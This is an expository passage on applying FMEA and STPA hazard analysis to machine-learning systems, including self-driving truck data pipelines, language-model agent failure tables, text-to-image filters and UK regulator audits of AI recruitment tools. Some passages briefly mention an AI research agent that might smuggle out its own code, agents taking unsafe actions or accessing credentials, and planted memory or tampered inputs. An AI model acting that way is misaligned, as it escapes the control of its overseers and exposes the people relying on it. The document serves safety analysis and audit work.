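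Some of the mitigations would not prevent the failures they are listed against. Software that generates new input features will not necessarily detect that someone scaled an old one wrongly. Elsewhere in the paper, Schmitt and colleagues list checks for integrity, accuracy and completeness as the mitigation for delays in data ingestion, but a complete set of year-old images would pass those checks. For the choice of a wrong algorithm, they list automatic tuning, which only finds the best settings for that algorithm. In their conference slides, they replaced this last entry with better advice, such as training several models and comparing them. An auditor who checked only that every row had a control would have passed both versions.

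The template also mixes causes and effects. Its cause column includes "Poor handling of missing values can introduce biases", which contains both. The team should split such entries before scoring them, because occurrence is rated for the cause and severity for the effect.

### A person on the hard shoulder

Suppose a developer wants its truck to recognise people on the hard shoulder of a motorway. The engineers request images of people standing and walking, but don't think of a driver crouching beside a broken-down car to change a wheel.

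This failure takes the least effort to prevent at the first step. Schmitt and colleagues recommend involving domain experts, and a breakdown mechanic would probably have mentioned crouching drivers. If the request omits crouching drivers, the recording vehicles may still pass a few by chance. For the second step, Schmitt and colleagues recommend deliberately searching for rare events, including with software that picks out unfamiliar scenes.

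The few images could then get lost. A labeller might draw a single box around the car and the person and call it "car". A second labeller could catch the mistake, but the 2025 pipeline had no separate step for labelling. At the fourth step, an automatic filter looks for outliers, and a crouching person in a set of standing people is an outlier. If the filter deletes outliers, a control against bad data removes images the model needs, so someone should look through the discarded images.

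Training and tuning offer little protection against gaps in the data. In cross-validation, the team might split the data into five parts and test on each part in turn after training on the other four. If crouching people are missing from all five parts, the results will look good every time. Error analysis, the eighth step, can reveal the problem only if the test images include crouching people. Even then, if 20 of the 10,000 people in those images are crouching, missing all 20 lowers the share of people the model finds by only 0.2 percentage points.

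Deployment can hide the gap further. In tests, the truck's radar may detect the broken-down car, so the truck changes lanes and passes the test even though the camera model never detected the person. Schmitt and colleagues list this kind of masking as a failure and recommend performance thresholds. The threshold has to apply to the camera model separately, or the radar will keep masking the error.

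An independent test set helps only if its collectors do not work from the same incomplete request. Driving on real roads avoids that problem but takes a long time. If a truck passes a crouching driver once every 50,000 km on average, a 50,000 km test has a 37 per cent chance of including none. The developer would need about 150,000 km for a 95 per cent chance of at least one.

On the road, the truck might keep to its lane at 90 km/h and pass within a metre of the crouching driver. The last barrier is then an onboard control. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that checks an AI component against formal rules while it runs and triggers a safe state if the component fails. One rule could be that every object the laser scanner tracks for half a second must also appear in the camera model's output. This rule would catch the camera model's failure to detect the driver if the scanner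 picks them up, but the monitor would miss failures that no rule covers.

Even after a near miss, the developer may not learn of the failure. Drift monitoring only detects changes, so it would not flag crouching drivers, who are as rare as before. A log of the camera model's detections omits anyone the model missed. The developer needs an independent signal, such as the truck's distance from anything the scanner found on the shoulder.

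### The 2026 revision and the evidence

*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) added two stages to the pipeline. "Step Zero" defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system before anyone requests data. A new Step 5 covers how the team constructs the ground truth (the correct answers the model learns from) or, for a system that learns by trial and error, the reward signal. Both stages fill large gaps. In the 2025 talk, Torc's panel had insisted that a separate hazard analysis must come first and used labelling errors as an example of what the method would find.

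The revision also has new scoring criteria, because the usual definitions of severity, occurrence and detection turned out to be ambiguous when teams applied them to ML development. In a factory, for example, occurrence is the share of parts with a defect. But when a team leaves crouching drivers out of a data request, the mistake happens once and affects every truck that runs the model. One careful engineer could score its occurrence as 1 and another as 10, depending on whether they count mistakes or trucks.

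The 2026 paper illustrates the two new stages with an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot. It also matches the worksheet to the requirements of five standards and technical documents, including ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. This matching makes the method easier to use in certification.

Nobody has published a measurement of the method's effect on safety. The 2025 paper was conceptual and called for a proof of concept. The abstract of the 2026 paper describes the method as "proven" and mentions safety benefits, but gives no count of errors, near misses or crashes with and without it. Both papers are also the developers' own descriptions of their method. TÜV Rheinland's involvement does not amount to an outside assessment, because its engineer was a co-author and had worked at Torc until about a year before the talk.

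Crash statistics could not soon show whether a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) worksheet makes a model safer. One panellist gave ten failures per billion hours as an example target for a critical function, and added that the FMEA does not determine how rigorous the controls must be. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 trucks driving 20 hours a day would average one failure about every 14 years. A controlled comparison would be much quicker. Two teams could build the same model, one with the worksheet and one without, and outside testers could count the faults remaining in each version.

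### Failure modes of language-model agents

A language-model agent plans a task and carries it out with software tools, for example by searching files, running commands or sending messages. It can fail long after development has ended, in ways that depend on what it reads and which permissions it has. In September 2026, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, published a table they call AI-FMEA. For each failure mode it gives typical causes, controls and a signal by which people or software might notice the failure. These are some of the entries, shortened:

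| Failure | Typical cause | Signal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning: unsound reasoning | Invented premises or forgotten constraints | Actions do not match the plan; repeated runs contradict each other | Check the reasoning before the agent acts; hand over to a person |
| Action: unsafe step | Excess permissions or a mistaken target | Attempted destructive command; access to credentials | Minimal permissions, an independent gate, rollback |
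| Tool: failed call | Time-out or changed software | Sudden rise in tool errors; longer task runs | Monitor the tools; cut off failing ones |
| Interface: sensitivity to format | Reliance on surface cues | Result changes greatly after a rephrasing | Fixed formats with automatic checks |
| Memory: outdated or planted entries | Nothing expires, and nobody resolves conflicts | Repeated use of old or unsupported claims | Filter new entries; let old ones expire |
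| Several agents: lost information | Free-form summaries | Critical facts disappear between agents | Structured handovers with source excerpts |
| Several agents: harmful group behaviour | Badly designed roles or incentives | Conformity or deadlock | Arbitration; keep dissenting results |

Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. In a truck workshop, the technician might tighten wheel nuts to the wrong torque. No single component seems to have failed. Comparing the procedure with the current manual would help detect the error, and software that blocks superseded documents would help prevent it.

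A signal can prevent harm only if it arrives before the agent acts. Longer task runs may reveal a broken tool, but by then the agent may have sent the wrong order three times. Pan and colleagues therefore want every tool call, credential request and external message to pass through a gate that the agent cannot switch off. They suggest measuring the share of unsafe actions that the controls intercept before they have any outside effect. An auditor could base the detection score on that figure.

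Using a second agent as a checker may help less than it seems to. If two agents each miss 5 per cent of errors independently, both miss only 0.25 per cent. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If they always did, the pair would still miss 5 per cent of errors.

The evidence for AI-FMEA is also thin. Pan and colleagues present it in a perspective paper with three case studies, which concern autonomous cars, an image classifier and a simulation of perception errors. None tests the table on a language-model agent. The table has no scores, so a user who wants to rank the failures has to add them.

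### Signs that a list is incomplete

No auditor can prove that a list of failures is complete, but some gaps are easy to find. Schmitt and colleagues describe 37 failures in the text of their 2025 paper, exactly three for each of the first eight steps. Data collection and model tuning are unlikely to have the same number of ways to go wrong, so Schmitt and colleagues probably stopped at three and left others out.

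An auditor can first check whether the list covers the whole lifecycle. The eleven steps began with a data request and ended with feedback, so they covered neither the system's purpose nor its retirement. Step Zero covers the purpose, but a truck company would still need to ask what happens when it retires a model that other software depends on.

The next check uses the template's guide words, which are short prompts such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little". The auditor applies each word to every step and looks for combinations with no listed failure. For the last step, the paper lists missing or ignored feedback and late updates, but not incorrect feedback, which would occur if a safety driver took the wheel and recorded the wrong reason. The paper also treats a security breach during ingestion as a danger to sensitive data, but leaves out deliberate interference, in which an intruder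 changes the data and so the truck's behaviour.

Two teams can also draw up lists of failures independently. If one finds 40 failures, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. The combined list has 50 entries, so by this estimate both teams missed about ten. The estimate is usually too low, since engineers with similar training tend to find the same obvious failures. The second team should therefore include people with different jobs, such as truck drivers and mechanics.

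Both teams need to agree on the scope first. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), a study of text-to-image systems, warns that results can differ drastically with the scope of the analysis. The surroundings of a driverless vehicle make this harder. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) notes that it is hard to find a complete or even representative set of scenes in which to examine the effects of a failure. In the talk, Torc's panel likewise said that its method is not a complete solution for failures that nobody has thought of.

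### Incident records

After an incident, the auditor can look for the row that describes it. If there is no such row, the list had a gap; otherwise, the control was missing, badly designed or not operating. Schmitt and colleagues recommend updating the template after every failure in the field. Pan and colleagues do this with an established engineering routine, a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), in which staff record each failure, find its cause and check whether the repair worked.

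Incident records can also be used to estimate what share of future incidents will be of a new type. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of failure types that have occurred exactly once by the total number of incidents. If a company has recorded 200 incidents and 14 types have occurred only once, about 7 per cent of the next incidents will be of a type it has never seen. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, so a new model or route makes it unreliable. It also misses failures that nobody notices, like the crouching driver.

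Some engineers use software to calculate the scores from such records. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews these attempts, including one that predicted faults in industrial equipment with about 95 per cent accuracy. Unrecorded failures cannot raise any score, and the review cautions more generally that the results depend on how representative the data are.

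For an occurrence score, the auditor needs to know how often the system ran as well as how often it failed. Pan and colleagues show why with 479 disengagements, moments when a test car left autonomous mode, which four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They estimated the monthly trend for each company from this model:

expected disengagements in a month = miles driven × e^(a + b × month)

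If b is negative, disengagements per mile are falling. For Waymo, b was −0.021, or about 2 per cent fewer disengagements per mile each month, with a standard error of 0.011. The counts varied more than the model assumes, and correcting for this raised the standard error to 0.016, so the true trend could be anything from a 5 per cent fall to a 1 per cent rise per month. An auditor should not lower an occurrence score on that evidence. For Cruise and Pony AI, the improvement was still clear after the correction.

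Agent developers rarely publish how much their agents are used, the equivalent of miles driven. Twelve unauthorised actions in a thousand tool calls are much more alarming than twelve in ten million. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident accounts that lack such figures only to learn about causes, not to calculate rates. They want developers to log the task, the system version, the tools used and the permissions checked, along with a measure of use such as task-hours or tool calls.

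## A text-to-image system analysed for failures between its parts

A text-to-image system turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The public version usually combines at least three models: one screens the prompt, one draws the picture and one screens the result. Different teams build and adjust these models, so a harmful picture can reach a user simply because one team did not give another the information it needed.

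*Beyond the ML Model* compares how failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) deal with failures between a system's parts. STPA examines how people, teams and software direct one another, so it can reveal hazards that arise when no part has failed. Shalaleh Rismani, a researcher at McGill University and Google, led both analyses, with feedback from three co-authors.

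### From training data to storyboard

The study covers three stages. First, engineers filter a large collection of captioned images to make a training set. Next, a company combines the finished model with a prompt filter and an image filter in a public demo. Finally, a filmmaker uses the demo to sketch a storyboard for a client.

Rismani and her co-authors held workshops with 15 professional artists and interviewed eight people who had developed, evaluated or released text-to-image models. The interview guide asked participants to leave out confidential information, so the analysts had to assume a plausible division of work between teams. Rismani then spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage.

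For the FMEA of the first stage, she took six filtering steps from the public documentation of Parti, a Google model. They include filters for sensitive data, sexual content and text in other languages. For each filter, she asked what would happen if it did nothing, caught too little, caught too much or did something unintended. She found 22 failure modes, 12 with clear social or ethical consequences.

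One of the 22 failures starts with a filter that removes non-English text. The filter may also delete new English words, or words that only certain social groups use. The model then cannot draw what those words describe, so it is less useful to artists from those groups. The analysts knew of no wide public discussion of this failure.

Here too, the risk priority number ranks a less severe failure above a more severe one. A filter that removes harmless data along with sensitive data, leaving the training set too small, scores 8 × 7 × 2 = 112. Failing to filter out sensitive data at all scores only 10 × 4 × 2 = 80.

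### STPA step by step

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) divides the method into four stages. The analyst starts by identifying the losses, which are any harm, damage or cost that the people concerned find unacceptable. Rismani derived six from the workshops and interviews: loss of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation.

The analyst then identifies hazards, which in STPA are system states that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. A training set full of harmful pictures is a hazard even before the model has generated any images. The study lists three hazards for the data stage: the training set contains badly matched images and captions, it contains harmful content, or it lacks diversity. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the training set must not contain harmful content".

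The list of losses comes from artists and developers and includes none for the people in the training photographs, which is a serious gap. If a woman's face ends up in a fake nude, none of the six losses covers the harm to her, because the only reputation listed is that of the artist or the company. Every later step of STPA refers back to the losses, so an auditor should first check whose losses are on the list.

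In the second stage, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs what. Downward arrows show control actions, such as instructions and settings, and upward arrows show feedback. The "responsible ML team" is at the top of the study's diagram for the data stage. It decides what a good training set may contain and gives requirements to the product team. The product team designs the filters that act on the data and sets their thresholds.

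The third stage takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA distinguishes four kinds of unsafe control action, and the text-to-image study has examples of all four:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone does not give the control action | The responsible ML team does not update the filter thresholds for a new product, so the old ones stay in force |
| Someone gives it and it causes a hazard | A new prompt filter blocks most of what users want to enter |
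| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The responsible ML team sends the filtering requirements too late |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | An artist stops entering prompts after the first few disappointing pictures |

The last stage looks for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about.

### Filtering requirements that arrive too late

As an example of the third row of the table, suppose the product team filters its images on 1 March and starts training on 10 March, but the requirements don't arrive until 15 March. They include a rule to remove medical photographs of patients, and no filter for these exists yet. The existing filters worked as designed, but the photographs are in the training set. According to the study, late requirements can lead to all three hazards of the data stage.

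*Beyond the ML Model* lists three typical causes of unsafe control actions, and each suggests a reason the requirements might be late. Feedback may be missing because nobody told the responsible ML team about the new dataset. The team may have a wrong picture of what it directs (its "process model"), for instance if it believes the engineers are reusing last year's data. Or its decision rule may be bad, such as a rule to review data only before a product launch, long after training has ended.

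An automatic notice about every new dataset would solve the first scenario, and a shared register showing which data each model uses would solve the second. For the third, the company could lock the training software until the responsible ML team has signed the requirements. The lock would also help with the other two, although a team under pressure may sign a hastily written list.

An auditor can check such a control with very little technical access by comparing the date of the requirements, the date of filtering and the start of training for each of the last ten models. If the requirements came last in four of the ten cases, the control does not work, however good the filters are.

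### What only STPA found

The two methods produced the same total, 47 entries each:

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) | Example of what STPA added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 22 | 22 | Filtering requirements reach the product team too late |
| Integration | 14 | 16 | The product team never sees the results of the image filter |
| Use | 11 | 9 | The client gives the filmmaker late or overly strict requirements |

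Both methods revealed filters that catch too much or too little, including the one that deletes new English words. STPA revealed the problems between people. In the integration stage, for example, the product team adjusts the drawing model, but the responsible-ML team designs the image filter. Without feedback from that filter, the product team may set the wrong limits on what the model can draw and not find out.

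FMEA came close to identifying the late requirements. One row of its worksheet lists "no requirement to filter" as the cause of unfiltered sensitive data, but the worksheet has no field for who should have set the requirement, or when. STPA, however, has no likelihood scores, so a team with 47 unsafe control actions and time for only ten needs another way to choose among them.

Part of the difference comes from where the analysts drew the boundaries. For the use stage, they limited the FMEA to entering prompts, generating pictures and selecting them, which excluded the client. The STPA diagram included the client. An FMEA can also find bad handovers between teams if its scope covers them. Torc's worksheet for self-driving trucks, for example, starts with the data request and lists an incomplete request as a failure. So the study shows that STPA leads an analyst to look at communication, but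 it doesn't show that FMEA can't find communication failures.

The equal totals are weak evidence about which method is better, because one counts failure modes and the other counts unsafe control actions. The same person also did both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have influenced the other. None of the authors had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they call the results a proof of concept. Nobody checked whether the predicted failures happen in a real company.

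The published record also has gaps. The appendix is supposed to list all the unsafe control actions, but it gives only eight of the 16 for integration and repeats those eight under data processing. The tables for the use stage refer to a fourth hazard that the study never defines. An auditor who received a file like this from a company would have to send it back, because nobody could trace the findings.

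### Thirty practitioners on the two methods

Before this study, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who deal with the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). Most were researchers, advisers or managers, and only two were engineers.

The practitioners had no common definition of risk. Some took it to mean harm to users or society, others a breach of the company's AI principles or of human rights. They looked for risks by brainstorming, reading about similar products, testing models and questioning product teams about their methods. Four of the six companies had a formal ethics review, but where the review was optional, only some teams used it. After a launch, practitioners depended on users, journalists and outside auditors to report problems.

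The interviewer explained FMEA with a car tyre and STPA with a new surgical technique, and discussed each for about ten minutes. Participants liked the structure both methods would bring to their work. Some already did something like FMEA, but found that it doesn't account for the social setting where people use a product. They liked that STPA starts with the people who could lose something, though they expected it to be harder to learn and to need more cooperation between teams. One ethicist warned that a diagram replaces social relations with inadequate proxies.

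They described mainly organisational obstacles. Companies judge product teams by launches and research teams by publications, so a risk assessment that delays either is unwelcome. The people who find a risk often cannot make anyone fix it. A product manager thought companies would need to "hire an entirely new type of person" to use these methods.

One researcher said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of the entire system, which the second stage of STPA requires. Another said they often could not tell whether a harm was 10 or 90 per cent likely, which would make FMEA's occurrence score a guess.

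The participants had no training in safety engineering, and ten minutes is not long enough to judge a method. Their account of the obstacles deserves more weight, because they faced them every day. That account also makes the late filtering requirements more plausible, since a product team that wants to launch has little reason to wait for them.

### Is FMEA the wrong tool for AI?

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that FMEA is unsuitable for AI. She wrote the report for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023, and it appeared on a preprint server in June 2026.

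Khlaaf first distinguishes hardware failures from software failures. Electronic parts fail at random, for instance because of radiation, and engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from a design flaw and recur under the same conditions until someone changes the design. Engineers can therefore learn little about a design flaw from a part's failure rate. Like CSIRO's guide, Khlaaf also criticises FMEA for missing failures of the whole system. She accepts it for hardware components, within a wider framework, and names STPA among the techniques needed for interactions.

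Direct replies to Khlaaf are hard to find, but Rismani and colleagues had earlier defended methods such as FMEA and STPA as necessary but not enough. An auditor cannot use either method to decide whether a technology should exist. Applying one might make software that guesses people's gender slightly safer, but would not resolve the objection to automating such guesses. On this view, FMEA makes an auditor go through every step and write down what could go wrong, but does not guarantee a complete list. The filter that deletes new words supports this view, because the analysts found it by asking questions and needed no failure rate.

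Khlaaf is right about interactions, but her point about random failures goes too far. A systematic flaw can still have a measurable rate if the inputs vary, as the hip-fracture detector's miss rates in Adelaide and at Stanford show. Each rate is useful for its own hospital but misleading for the other. Khlaaf proposes that developers define an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system should work, and assess the risks of each application separately. An occurrence score can be meaningful within those limits.

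Her alternative also needs probabilities, because it ranks hazards by multiplying likelihood by severity. She leaves how to estimate likelihood to future research, so replacing FMEA would not remove the guesswork. Some FMEAs, such as the ones for truck software and for training data, also examine steps of work rather than parts. The objection is strongest against a company that presents a worksheet full of low scores as proof of safety.

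### STPA for frontier models and agents

Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, publish safety frameworks that describe how they handle dangerous capabilities. Mylius found that the frameworks mention workshops, expert discussions and forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. He applied STPA to a single worked example, an AI agent that does research inside such a company and might smuggle out its code, and concluded that the method can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss.

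An obvious objection is the amount of work involved. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) notes that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Still, in a pilot at Google that Mylius cites, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

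Language models could do some of the writing. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they worked through the checklist of unsafe control actions effectively. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses one this way and finds hazards including an unlogged model call, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. An auditor who receives an STPA written with such a tool should ask for the tool's logs and model version.

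In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to a calendar agent with tools for listing events, changing them and sending emails. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The appointment clashes with a work meeting, so the agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. Each tool works correctly, but the email to the colleague mentions the appointment.

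The analysis starts with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy, and the colleagues value timely news about their meetings. The corresponding losses are a leak and a late message. From these, Doshi and colleagues derive two rules that software outside the agent can enforce:

- An email must not contain data that are private to the recipient, meaning data the recipient may not see.
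- After every change to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to each participant.

They tested the rules in a formal model, a logical description of the agent, using software that searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people.

This is much stronger evidence than a check by a second language model that usually detects private details. But the guarantee applies only to the formal model and depends on correct labels. If the calendar mislabels the appointment as public, the rule lets it through. The researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules in a real agent. They also left out much of STPA, including the diagram and the four kinds of unsafe control action, so their example provides little evidence about whether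 the full method would find more.

### Audits across system boundaries

Since the 1960s, aerospace companies have audited how parts work together. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for similar audits of AI. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that examine connections beyond the model. Of these, 38 propose an audit approach instead of applying an existing one.

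The 58 documents cover connections between components, between a system and its surroundings, and between several AI systems. One of the documents is the audit of the hip-fracture detector. Only 17 concern general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems, although thousands of products now run on models from a few companies. The documents mention 33 qualities that an audit might assess, mostly familiar ones like performance and transparency. Six mention compatibility, meaning whether the connections between parts work together.

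Tests across company boundaries are rarer still. Davis and colleagues give no exact count, but report that auditors usually assessed the supplier's model and the customer's product separately. Suppliers and customers rarely worked together to trace a risk between the model and the product. Outside vendors took part in about a quarter of the audits, usually to provide information. Limited access is a large part of the problem, because the supplier knows the model and the customer knows how people use it.

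Some audits are also presented as covering more than they test. Davis and colleagues mention an audit of melanoma classifiers that refers to AI systems but measures only how well the models classify images. The review's searches ended in November 2024, so it missed recent work on agents.

A company that builds a picture service on another firm's model can test the whole system without the supplier's help. It runs a fixed set of prompts, including some in slang and in other languages, through the prompt filter, the model and the image filter together, and repeats the test whenever the supplier changes the model. If more harmful pictures get through after an update, the combination has become less safe, even if the supplier's own tests show an improvement. The company will probably need the supplier's help to find out why.

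## The UK privacy regulator's audits of AI recruitment tools

A recruiter that buys software to sort job applications depends on the software's supplier. An applicant who gets a wrong score may never hear from the recruiter or the supplier.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, has a toolkit for auditing both buyers and suppliers of AI systems. From August 2023 to May 2024, its auditors examined firms that develop or provide AI recruitment tools, and the ICO published the findings in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024).

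### The audit toolkit

The ICO wrote the toolkit for its own staff. Someone then used the Freedom of Information Act to ask for every document the regulator uses to audit AI, and for redacted examples of finished audits. The ICO replied in August 2023, and its disclosure log lists the request as *IC-243905-N0J1* (2023).

The central document is a workbook that the ICO calls its AI working paper. Version 1.0 dates from March 2022. Companies are more likely to know the ICO's separate public toolkit for assessing their own risks. According to ITPro's *ICO launches AI risk assessment toolkit for businesses*, the toolkit builds on an auditing framework that ICO staff developed after industry leaders asked for help in 2019.

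Each row of the working paper describes one control in five columns. The first names the control and the second gives its objective. The third describes the risk if the control is missing and usually cites the article of the law the organisation would breach. The fourth lists indicators, which are concrete signs that the control exists and works, and the last suggests documents that could serve as evidence.

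The working paper starts with a control, so it omits any failure that nobody wrote a control for. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can include such a failure because it identifies failures before looking for controls.

The working paper has 97 controls in 13 subject areas:

| Subject area | Controls | Example of what the auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 8 | A map of data flows that covers every supplier |
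| Transparency | 4 | Tests of whether people understand the privacy notice |
| Lawful basis | 8 | A documented legal ground for each use of the data |
| Contracts and third parties | 15 | The level of accuracy the buyer decided to accept before the purchase |
| Data minimisation | 4 | Deletion of training data that nobody needs any more |
| Individual rights | 7 | A way to erase one person's data from the system |
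| Staff training | 10 | Developers who know how to recognise bias |
| Data protection risk management | 9 | Proof that safeguards were in place before processing began |
| Security and integrity | 13 | Limits on queries, so that attackers cannot extract personal data |
| Trade-offs | 4 | Senior approval of a choice between accuracy and ease of explanation |
| Statistical accuracy | 5 | A test plan with tolerances for errors |
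| Discrimination and bias | 6 | A limit beyond which the organisation stops using the system |
| Human review | 4 | Reviewers with the time and authority to overrule the system |

Statistical accuracy and human review have nine controls between them, while contracts have 15. An auditor who gave every control equal time would therefore spend longer on contracts than on those two areas combined. However, some of the contract controls concern accuracy and bias.

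Many rows have one objective for the "buyer" of a system and another for its "builder". Under discrimination, for example, the buyer should check before purchase that the system does not discriminate, and the builder should have a documented way to find discriminatory outputs before release. A few rows apply to only one side. Liu and colleagues divided the work similarly between hospitals and developers in their medical audit procedure.

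Some of the indicators are demanding. The organisation should have worked out how long a meaningful human review takes and given its reviewers a manageable caseload. It should also run "mystery shopping" exercises, in which it feeds in misleading data to see whether the reviewers disagree with the AI when they should. This is like hiding confirmed melanomas among the photographs a dermatologist has to check.

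### Change management as a worked example

The governance area includes two rows on change management. The first reads as follows, in shortened form:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | A written policy for managing new versions of the AI system and other changes |
| Objective | Buyers and builders both have an effective process that follows current good practice |
| Risk | A problem during an update could cause a data breach or damage personal data, in breach of the legal duties of security and accountability |
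| Indicators | Measures to control releases; a communication plan; a log of all changes with dates and recipients; no sign of overly frequent updates; a review of contracts after significant changes |
| Suggested evidence | The release process, release templates, change logs and records of past upgrades |

Suppose a supplier releases a new version of its CV-scoring tool on 1 June. The auditor reads the release policy, finds the June release in the log, and checks who approved it and which customers received it. If customers are using a version that isn't in the log, the control is not operating, even if the policy is good.

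The second row covers communication. The builder should consult buyers before a release, leave enough time to train them and help them update their data protection impact assessment (DPIA). If the new version scores most applicants ten points lower, a recruiter that invites everyone above 70 needs to know, or it will reject people it would have invited before the update. The auditor can detect poor communication by asking the recruiter when it learned of the update and what it did in response.

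Neither row covers whether the new version works well. Testing the accuracy of changes before release is a separate control, under statistical accuracy. If the audit leaves out that area, the auditor could find no fault with the update log even if every update made the tool worse.

Another questionable indicator is frequent updates, which the ICO treats as a possible sign that nobody checks releases properly. A firm that releases small, automatically tested changes every day may have better control than one that releases a single large change every year. An auditor learns more by examining how a few releases were tested than by counting releases.

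### How the ICO conducts and rates an audit

The ICO chooses which organisations to audit based on risk, using sources such as complaints, reported data breaches and press coverage. It also considers organisations that volunteer. It can force an audit, but most are consensual.

*A Guide to ICO Audit* describes the usual procedure. The auditors and the organisation first agree which subject areas to cover. The organisation then sends its policies, technical specifications and DPIAs, which help the auditors judge the design of its controls. Over three to five days, the auditors interview staff and inspect records to see whether the controls operate, with "testing of controls" where appropriate. The organisation later accepts, partly accepts or rejects each recommendation.

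The ICO concedes that a visit this short cannot be conclusive. A team that went through all 97 controls together in five eight-hour days would have about 25 minutes for each. All the auditors train in internal auditing, and some also qualify as lead auditors in information security. The guide lists backgrounds including data protection casework, policing, IT services and financial audit, but does not mention machine learning. Such a team can easily check whether a firm has a test plan, but may find it harder to judge whether the test set suits the task.

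The auditors give each control a colour, and the workbook calculates a rating for the whole subject area. In its sample entries, green counts as 1, yellow as 2, amber as 3 and red as 4, and the average determines whether the area gets high, reasonable, limited or very limited assurance.

Averaging can hide a serious failure. Suppose three of the four human-review controls are green, but the first is red because reviewers have no authority to overrule the tool. The average is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.75. In the sample entries, averages of 1.5 and 2.2 both produce a "reasonable" rating, so this area would also be rated "reasonable". The colours are ranks, so averaging them has the same flaw as multiplying FMEA scores.

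Each recommendation also gets a priority. A blank report template, the ICO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Protection Audit Report*, defines four levels:

| Priority | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Urgent | Clear and immediate risk to the organisation's ability to comply with the law |
| High | Risk that the organisation should tackle at the earliest opportunity to avoid a breach of the law |
| Medium | Medium-level risk that can wait longer, or that existing controls already reduce |
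| Low | Improvement to existing controls, or completion of plans already under way |

The top two levels refer to breaches of the law, whereas severity in FMEA refers to the effect on the patient or road user. An error that harms many applicants can be urgent only if it also puts the organisation at risk of breaking data protection law.

The rest of the template has space for a system overview, the ratings, detailed findings for each area and data-flow diagrams. The detailed findings would show the red control, but the ICO publishes only an executive summary. A disclaimer says not to compare the report with other ICO reports, because the auditors tailor the scope to each organisation.

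### The recruitment audits

In its recruitment audits, the ICO examined the same areas at every firm to look for common problems. All the audits were consensual. They covered three kinds of tool: software that searches databases for potential candidates, software that scores applications and CVs, and software that assesses people through games, written answers or interviews.

The ICO excluded tools that process biometric data, such as those that detect emotions in video interviews, because it was preparing separate guidance on them. It also excluded generative AI, although it knew recruiters were increasingly using it. The results therefore don't cover a recruiter who pastes 50 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five.

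The audits had ten scope areas, down from 13 in the working paper. The ICO merged governance, training, lawful basis and individual rights into one area, and accuracy and bias into another. It also added an area on the use of personal data to train and test AI.

Altogether, the auditors made 296 recommendations and issued 42 advisory notes. The firms fully accepted 97 per cent of the recommendations and partly accepted the rest. The ICO later followed up with some firms that still had significant risks and confirmed that they had made some progress in carrying out its advice.

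The ICO reports what "most" or "several" providers did without saying how many it audited. A problem found at several of eight providers would be much more widespread than one found at several of 40.

### "At least better than random"

Most providers had tested their tools for accuracy before launch, and most repeated the tests afterwards. They used standard measures, including the area under the curve, which the hip-fracture study also used, but set their own minimum targets. Some kept only data points that matched the expected results almost perfectly, while others also accepted weak correlations.

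One provider had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test and relied on it being "at least better than random". This is a very low standard. Suppose 100 people apply, 20 of them would do the job well, and the recruiter invites 20. A random draw would find four of the good candidates on average. A tool that found five would be better than random but would still miss 15 of the good candidates.

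The ICO was fairly lenient in this case. The tool gave only indicative grades in a few narrow areas, the provider had explained this to hiring managers in training, and the tool learned from the grades they corrected. The ICO added that the same standard would usually not be enough for a tool that makes decisions without human intervention.

The distinction between advice and decisions is reasonable but easy to overstate. The ICO warns that AI scores with limited scientific validity may influence recruiters. A manager with 300 applications may well start with the highest grades and stop reading once they have enough people to interview. Managers can also correct a wrong grade only if they read the application closely enough to notice the error.

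High accuracy isn't always reassuring either, because it is measured against whatever the provider counts as correct. One audited tool predicted whether a recruiter would move a candidate to the next stage. If recruiters have been turning down good applicants over 50, such a tool can score well by turning them down too.

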